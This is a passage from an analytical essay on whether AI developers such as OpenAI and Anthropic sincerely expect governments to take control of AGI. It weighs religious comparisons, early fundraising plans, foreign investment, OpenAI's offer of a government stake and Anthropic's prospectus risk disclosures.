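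OpenAI's staff fit Geraci's pattern only partly. Many expect a new world, but they are not known to have said much about new bodies. Ancient apocalypses also assured their readers that the righteous would win in the end, and Hubinger gives no such assurance. The boomers resemble Geraci's subjects much more closely than the doomers do.

MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* instead compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. As with Hao's comparison, readers still need to know whether the believers have good evidence.

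### How far the comparison holds

The chant and the effigy loosely qualify as religious rituals, but similar practices exist outside religion. Sports crowds chant, and thousands of people from the San Francisco area travel to the Nevada desert every summer for Burning Man, where they watch a giant wooden figure burn.

Religious movements also tend to have leaders whose followers defer to them. Sutskever was the obvious candidate at OpenAI, but the staff did not show him that deference. When he helped dismiss Altman, most of them threatened to leave with Altman. Some feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares, according to the article on Slashdot.

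The most important test is whether evidence could change the believers' minds. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture, and there should be convincing chatbots. Robotics remains unsolved. Convincing chatbots took about five years, and the mathematics took longer, though Axios reports that in September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Sutskever was much too confident about timing, but events could prove his predictions wrong.

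Hao's claim that belief in AGI has no scientific basis was already too strong in 2025, because developers had spent years measuring how models improve with more data and computing power. The trend may not continue, but extrapolating from it is not an act of faith. The advances of 2026 have weakened her claim further. Her criticism of the boomers has held up better, because measurements of a model's abilities can't show who will have enough to eat.

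Not all believers conclude that they must control AGI themselves. Coxon and Kokotajlo left their companies, and Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge.

The comparison with religion helps explain some behavior that money alone does not explain. Early employees accepted lower pay, and colleagues who agreed that AGI was near still split bitterly over who could be trusted with it. The comparison also helps explain why people keep building something they fear. If they believe that AGI is coming anyway and that only the right people can make it safe, leaving the field seems like abandoning a duty.

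None of this shows that the predictions are false. The first atomic bomb worked even though Robert Oppenheimer named its test Trinity, apparently after a religious poem by John Donne, and later said the explosion had reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad Gita. A resemblance to religion is still a reason for caution, since people have announced the end of the world many times and like to believe things that give them a heroic role. Readers can reasonably ask people who talk this way for better evidence, but they should then examine it.

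### Does strong language fit the stakes?

Many insiders would reply that they speak strongly because the danger is great. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. An engineer who thought a crowded bridge had a 10 percent chance of collapsing would be wrong to mention it calmly and in passing. If Hubinger's estimate is about right, measured language would mislead people more than alarm would.

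This is a good defense of alarm, but it depends on a personal estimate that no agreed method can check. It also does not justify messianic framing. Even if the danger is serious, it doesn't follow that the alarmed person's employer should build the technology, unless someone worse would otherwise build it first. In January 2018 Brockman saw the same stakes as a reason for restraint, telling Musk that because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race.

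Amodei thinks the alarming rhetoric about AI in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2026 politicians were mostly interested in AI's opportunities even though the danger was closer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote his own essay to jar people, so his objection seems to be to alarm without evidence.

Critics suspect a more selfish motive. An essay summarized in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* accuses Altman of presenting OpenAI as "humanity's champion", and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes talk of AGI as central to the companies' pitch to investors. This suspicion is more plausible for executives who say their company must win than for researchers who resign in protest.

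### From a decisive event to state control

Apocalyptic framing takes Aschenbrenner's premise of a decisive advantage to its extreme. If AGI arrives at a particular moment, and whoever has it first can stop everyone else from getting it, that owner could rule everyone else, so any government that understood this would want to own it first.

OpenAI's founders had made most of this argument by 2017, although in the "AGI dictatorship" email they feared rule by Hassabis or Musk, not by governments. Two months before that email, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that he completely agreed and listed three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". In its commentary on the exchange,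 OpenAI mentions the for-profit stage but not the government one.

Brockman's list is better evidence than Altman's reported warning about nationalization because it has a known date, a named author and only two known readers. It suggests that in 2017 Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, saw a government project as the natural last stage and was unsure only about the timing. The list does not include how much control the government would have or whether OpenAI would remain a private company. Sutskever's later remark about a bunker is consistent with this view, since scientists would need shelter before a release only if the release were momentous.

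The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the first owner could stop everyone else. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it neither ruled the world nor prevented the Soviet Union from building its own. Leading AI developers have so far been only months apart. The usual reply is that AI, unlike a bomb, could help build its own successor, so a small lead might grow.

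Officials can also accept the premise without taking over AI development. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause by saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that thinks this way will want AGI to be built in its own country, but it may still leave the work to private companies, as the soft nationalization thesis predicts.

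### If AI advances gradually

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman argued that the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, "happens bit by bit" rather than in a single moment. He described progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

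If Altman is right, AGI will not arrive suddenly, and there will be no single prize for a government to seize. But smooth progress can still be very fast. Altman considers the possibility that AI could let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. A six-month lead over a rival would then be worth five years of research at today's pace in the first case and sixty in the second. Gradual progress therefore rules out a decisive advantage only if it is fairly slow or rivals can quickly copy one another.

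thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not. The objection has some force, because Altman opens the essay by declaring that "the takeoff has started" and says much less about how to control what follows. Other executives have made similar announcements. prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, notes that Musk has also said the world has entered the singularity.

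Altman's view that change would be gradual has held up fairly well so far. According to Axios, OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia invoked the arrival of AGI when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the existing order continued. People who expected a single event can answer that superintelligence will be the decisive one. AGI and superintelligence do differ, but this answer again places the decisive event in the future, much as one would expect from Hao's comparison.

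OpenAI's official language had already changed. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* notes that the principles Altman published in April 2026 mention AGI only in passing. Shubham's *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands* (2026) reports that the principles include a promise to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Wider access to strong models would leave a government less to gain by taking over one company. However, OpenAI still keeps its best models' weights to itself, so a government that wanted those models would still go to OpenAI for them.

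Even if AI progresses gradually, there is still reason to expect government control, though in a less dramatic form. Governments came to regulate or own railways, electricity grids and telephone networks, although these developed gradually and none let its owner rule the world. Those networks were useful in war and hard to do without, and AI increasingly is too. American officials intervened twice in 2026, over a contract clause and then a possible jailbreak, without first deciding whether AGI had arrived.

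Gradual progress mainly weakens the case for drastic measures. Officials have more time to try contracts, safety reviews and export rules before they consider public ownership, and they gain less by seizing one developer when several others have similar models. An emergency merger of all the developers, or a bunker for their scientists, makes sense mainly if one event will decide everything. A government can want a say over which models companies release even without such an event.

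## How the expectation fits with raising money and selling products

Insiders who predict that governments will want their technology also need money to build it. Their prediction can limit a company's sales, for example by leading it to turn away a customer it considers dangerous. It can also help the company sell, since a product that every government wants must be valuable. Or executives may sincerely expect government control and make the same deals they would have made anyway.

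People's sacrifices for a belief are usually a better guide to their sincerity than how forcefully they state it. Developers have given up some things for theirs, but less than their language would suggest.

### A Chinese "Manhattan Project"

Farrow and Marantz report that in the summer of 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. When officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at later meetings. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. The official looked into the project, found no evidence that it existed, and concluded that Altman was using it as "a sales pitch". Altman says he does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly that way.

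In his reply, Altman disputes the wording but not the request for money. The official is anonymous and was recalling events from almost nine years earlier, but had checked the claim, which Altman apparently had not. China did publish a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to lead the world by 2030, and Musk was privately warning his co-founders about China that same month. Altman may therefore have exaggerated a real worry. But a published industrial plan is different from a crash program to build AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain billions from the exaggeration.

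In 2017 OpenAI's leaders seem to have seen state involvement at least partly as an opportunity. Altman asked intelligence officials for more money than OpenAI's founders had pledged in total, which he would probably not have done if he had dreaded a government takeover. Brockman's private plan from the same summer had a "government project" as its last stage.

Farrow and Marantz add that Altman used the Manhattan Project to tell officials that America had to hurry, but to tell people worried about safety that AGI required caution and international coordination. The history supports both lessons. Because he chose between them to suit his audience, the comparison is poor evidence of what he expected governments to do.

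### The countries plan

Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of developers that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Farrow and Marantz, drawing on several interviews and documents of the time, report that Brockman then countered that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff came to call this the "countries plan".

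Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told the reporters that Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Every government might have preferred that nobody pay OpenAI, but each would have feared being the only one that didn't. Clark said the plan implicitly made refusing to pay "kind of dangerous".

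This is the clearest known case of turning the expectation of government interest into a way to raise money. The plan could work only if governments believed that AGI would decide the balance of power. It would also have increased the risks that insiders feared, because a government that lost the bidding would have had a strong reason to steal the technology. The US government would almost certainly have intervened before an American company sold AGI to Russia.

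Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Hedley was appalled, and a junior researcher remembers thinking at a company meeting that the plan was insane. Later that month, after several employees talked about quitting, the company dropped the plan. Hedley thinks Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk that the plan would cause a war between great powers.

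Brockman maintains he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. An OpenAI representative said people had discussed, in general terms, ways to encourage countries to cooperate, such as "an International Space Station for AI". The representative called any stronger description "utterly ridiculous".

The two versions overlap more than the denial suggests. Clark describes an attempt to get money from governments, which is not quite the same as auctioning models to them, and Brockman may have thought of joint funding as cooperation. Clark now works for a competitor and Hedley opposed the plan from the start, which may bias their accounts. But both speak under their own names, and documents support them. Employees also talked of resigning, which would be an unusual response to a proposal for international cooperation.

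Altman soon tried another way to sell a stake in AGI before it existed. In January 2018 he invited at least seven billionaires, along with researchers and others, to an "A.G.I. weekend" at a Los Angeles hotel. He proposed a global cryptocurrency "redeemable for the attention of the AGI", which people would use to buy time on OpenAI's servers. Amodei called the idea absurd in his notes and wondered whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. A developer that sells access to AGI years in advance gives up much of its power to decide who will use it.

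### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Amodei, who had begun drafting the charter, pushed for the clause. Keeping the promise would have hurt OpenAI's business badly, because the company would have had to stop competing when AGI was close. The wording does not limit the promise to companies, so a government project could qualify.

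The promise soon conflicted with OpenAI's need for money. In the spring of 2019 the company was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei, who led the safety team, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Amodei later said that 80 percent of the charter "was just betrayed".

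According to Amodei's notes, Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until another colleague confirmed it to him directly. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei was building a case against Altman in the notes, but what a contract says is less open to interpretation than most of what they disagreed about.

Despite Microsoft's veto, OpenAI could still have acted on its promise by helping a rival without merging, for example by lending it researchers or computing power. But full assistance would probably have meant combining the two projects, and Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion, could now prevent that.

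A second restriction on Microsoft weakened more slowly. OpenAI originally excluded AGI from the technology it licensed to Microsoft and let its own board decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. In both cases OpenAI limited its business because of its beliefs about AGI, then relaxed the limit when it needed an investor's consent or money.

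### Foreign governments as partners and investors

Building the best models costs so much that few investors can pay for it. A technology executive told Farrow and Marantz that only the US government, the four or five largest American technology companies, the Saudis and the Emiratis could freely spend $100 billion a year. A developer that does not want to depend on the US government or a large technology company therefore has a strong reason to seek money from Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

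Hedley's notes from September 2018 record Altman wondering whether OpenAI would ever take "tens of billions" from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The next month, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Altman left the advisory board of Neom, the kingdom's planned desert city, as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's role in the killing became clear. A policy consultant remembers that Altman later asked about the consequences of taking Saudi money, such as sanctions or trouble with export controls, rather than whether it was wrong.

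In 2023 Altman began recruiting for a venture in which Gulf states would spend tens of billions of dollars on chip factories and data centers, some of them in the Middle East. US officials worried that the United Arab Emirates relied on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had reportedly leaked American technology to Beijing. The Biden administration withheld approval. The US government was therefore already deciding where an American developer could build two years before it took Fable 5 offline.

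Foreign fundraising also made Altman less trusted at home. He applied for a security clearance to join classified discussions of AI policy, but staff at RAND, which helped coordinate the process, objected to his pursuit of hundreds of billions of dollars from foreign governments, and he withdrew his application. An executive who expects the government to take a growing role in AI has good reason to want its trust, but Altman evidently thought the Gulf money was worth risking that trust.

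The Trump administration was more welcoming, and in May 2025 it rescinded its predecessor's export restrictions. That month OpenAI announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi that will use roughly as much electricity as Miami. Its local partner is G42, a state-controlled company run by the UAE's intelligence chief, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. OpenAI also started a program, OpenAI for Countries, to help other governments build data centers in coordination with Washington. The US government has a say in who takes part in this program, unlike in the countries plan.

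The case for the Abu Dhabi campus is that the Gulf states will buy AI from somebody, and American officials can set conditions on an American supplier. If OpenAI stayed away, a Chinese company might get the business. However, the host government could seize the buildings and any model weights inside. The campus could also be attacked, as Iran bombed American data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates in 2026. OpenAI's leaders had argued for secrecy partly because an authoritarian government might misuse AGI. They still put a major site in an autocracy, although that fear may have influenced the security terms.

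Anthropic has made a milder version of the same compromise. In 2025 Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round that September. The deal is easier to reconcile with Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies than a data center would be, because a shareholder without a board seat gets profits but no access to the model weights. It still gives autocracies a share of the wealth he expects AI to create.

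### Offering Washington a share

By July 2026, OpenAI was discussing giving the U.S. government a 5 percent stake in the company. At its $852 billion valuation, the stake would be worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute the same percentage to a public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. None of the three had said whether it would take part, and Congress would probably have to create the fund.

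The Trump administration had already bought into other companies. Besides its stake in Intel, it invested $400 million in the rare-earth producer MP Materials for effectively 15 percent of the company. In U.S. Steel it took a "golden share", which gave it a veto over plant closures and other major decisions but no equity. SAN points out that OpenAI, unlike these companies, offered a stake before the government asked for one. Under Altman's offer, the public would get a share of the profits while OpenAI kept control, which is the opposite of the U.S. Steel arrangement.

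Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, suggests offering the stake could improve relations with the administration and head off a public backlash. The offer is much closer to Trump's talk of sharing the gains with the public than to Sanders's bill, which would take half the stock along with board seats. Amodei preferred taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, which would also leave control with the companies.

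Giving up 5 percent to avoid losing 50 percent makes sense as insurance for shareholders if the gift cuts the chance of the larger loss by more than about ten percentage points, say from 15 percent to 4. That is a large effect to expect from one gift. But a government that owned the shares would also gain when OpenAI's share price rose, so officials would have a financial reason to treat the company gently. This is the plan's main drawback for the public, because a regulator is less likely to take a model off the market if doing so would cost the Treasury billions.

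The insurance may also fail. Congress could accept the 5 percent and pass Sanders's tax a few years later, because no Congress can bind the next one. A first stake might make a second easier to justify. The Intel agreement lets the government buy another 5 percent if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories.

Altman's condition that competitors also contribute protects OpenAI from falling behind them. It also makes the offer easier to announce, since OpenAI gives up nothing if the others refuse. Handing over the shares without waiting for competitors would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear a larger claim.

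### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. US law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue over a materially false or misleading statement in this document without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them, so executives have to be more careful in an S-1 than on a podcast.

Despite the law, some warnings in the document may not be sincere forecasts, because listing a risk costs a company almost nothing and omitting one that later materializes can be very expensive. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, but companies going public commonly list many, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list is still unusually long, at 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines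 AI's extraordinary risks*.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the company named investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its employees. It also listed the February ban and the June export restrictions and said similar actions could happen again.

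Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. SpaceX, by contrast, told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business. The Pentagon can hurt Anthropic only slightly by refusing to buy from it. By mid-June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's larger fear is that official hostility will frighten private customers, or that another export order will stop it from selling to them.

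Such an order would be particularly dangerous because Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not. It owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, the payments would come to between $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion every 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a few weeks without any sales, but a ban lasting a year or more would be harder to survive.

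Commentators differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 filing covers the risk of a government takeover. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) includes "possible nationalization" in a heading about the company's political risks. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the company may have left out the risk that the government seizes control of it. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalization in general terms but not the cheaper method Porcaro describes.

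In an ordinary company, he explains, votes and economic value go together. If it has 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could take the whole company for $200 million or a controlling 51 percent for $102 million. At Anthropic the two are separate. One special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the directors, and another gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Neither share carries any claim to the company's economic value, so the government could try to take just those two shares.

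The government would still owe compensation, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but Porcaro thinks the amount might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. Ordinary shareholders might struggle to claim much, since Anthropic had warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests. OpenAI may have a similar weakness, because a nonprofit with 26 percent of its stock appoints the entire board.

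The maneuver would be legally novel, and Porcaro expects lawsuits, departing engineers and skeptical judges. The discount may be smaller than he suggests. Buyers of whole companies routinely pay extra for control, and if a court valued control of Anthropic at only a tenth of $1.4 trillion, the government would owe $140 billion. The president would probably need authority from Congress, as in the steel case.

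OpenAI's filing offers no comparable evidence so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for public offerings in June, according to Schneier on Security. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how each company's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization, and included a mock version. Anthropic's wording became public the next month, but OpenAI is not known to have published its own.

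### Conviction or marketing

Cynics can reasonably argue that executives lose nothing by predicting that governments will want their product, and that the prediction can impress investors, attract recruits and frighten officials into spending money. Altman appears to have used it this way in the 2017 intelligence meetings.

But the prediction is an awkward pitch to investors, who may like hearing that a product is powerful enough to interest the Pentagon but do not want the government to take it. In June the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. Foreign customers have even more reason to worry, since an order from Washington can cut them off overnight.

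Anthropic's filing is also evidence against the idea that frightening people is mainly a way to sell shares. Mills calls its warnings the wildest in the history of public offerings. Thezvi, who follows the company closely, complained instead that Anthropic treated the danger too briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say, so both descriptions can be right. If warnings of doom attracted investors, a company about to sell shares would have little reason to tone them down.

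The best evidence of sincerity comes from choices that cost money, though each has another possible explanation.

| Choice | Cost | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Altman tells officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project | None at the time | Billions in public funding |
| Anthropic stops serving companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Several hundred million dollars in revenue, by Amodei's account | Goodwill in Washington; keeping Claude from Chinese competitors |
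| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million and, by its own account, billions in other business | Admiration from customers and staff |
| OpenAI offers the US government shares | About $43 billion, if the deal goes through | Avoiding a larger claim; better relations before a public offering |

Anthropic's decision to drop Chinese customers is the clearest case of a belief limiting sales. The company lost several hundred million dollars in revenue, a serious loss when its total for 2025 was only $4.6 billion. The decision fits a fear that a foreign government will obtain powerful AI, which is half of what insiders usually predict, but it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic expects its home government to take control.

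Refusing the Pentagon hurt Anthropic more than it could have expected, but it also won the company sympathy. After OpenAI took the work, many people deleted the ChatGPT app and at least two senior OpenAI employees left, one of them for Anthropic. The refusal is good evidence that Amodei meant what he said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but weak evidence that he expected a government takeover, since someone who thought a takeover likely might have avoided provoking one.

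OpenAI's offer of shares bears most directly on state control. A company would be unlikely to consider giving away $43 billion if its leaders thought a larger public claim was impossible. But they seem to fear a claim from voters who want a share of the money, as Karp and Sacks predicted, rather than from generals who want the technology.

As with security against foreign states, developers mostly accept expensive limits only if their competitors do the same. Altman wants every large developer to contribute shares. Anthropic supports slowing AI development but, in thezvi's reading of the filing, will not slow down on its own. Because of these conditions, the expectation of government control has limited the companies' business much less than outsiders would assume from their executives' warnings, though the conditions don't prove bad faith.

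Long-term plans may be better evidence of what executives expect than their speeches are. Anthropic has signed computing contracts that run into the 2030s, well past Aschenbrenner's date for a government project. These contracts are compatible with nationalization, because a new owner could take them over. The founders' special share is harder to reconcile with an expectation of nationalization. Thezvi expects the share to keep them in charge until well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. Founders who were confident that the government would take over before then would have had little reason to design it.
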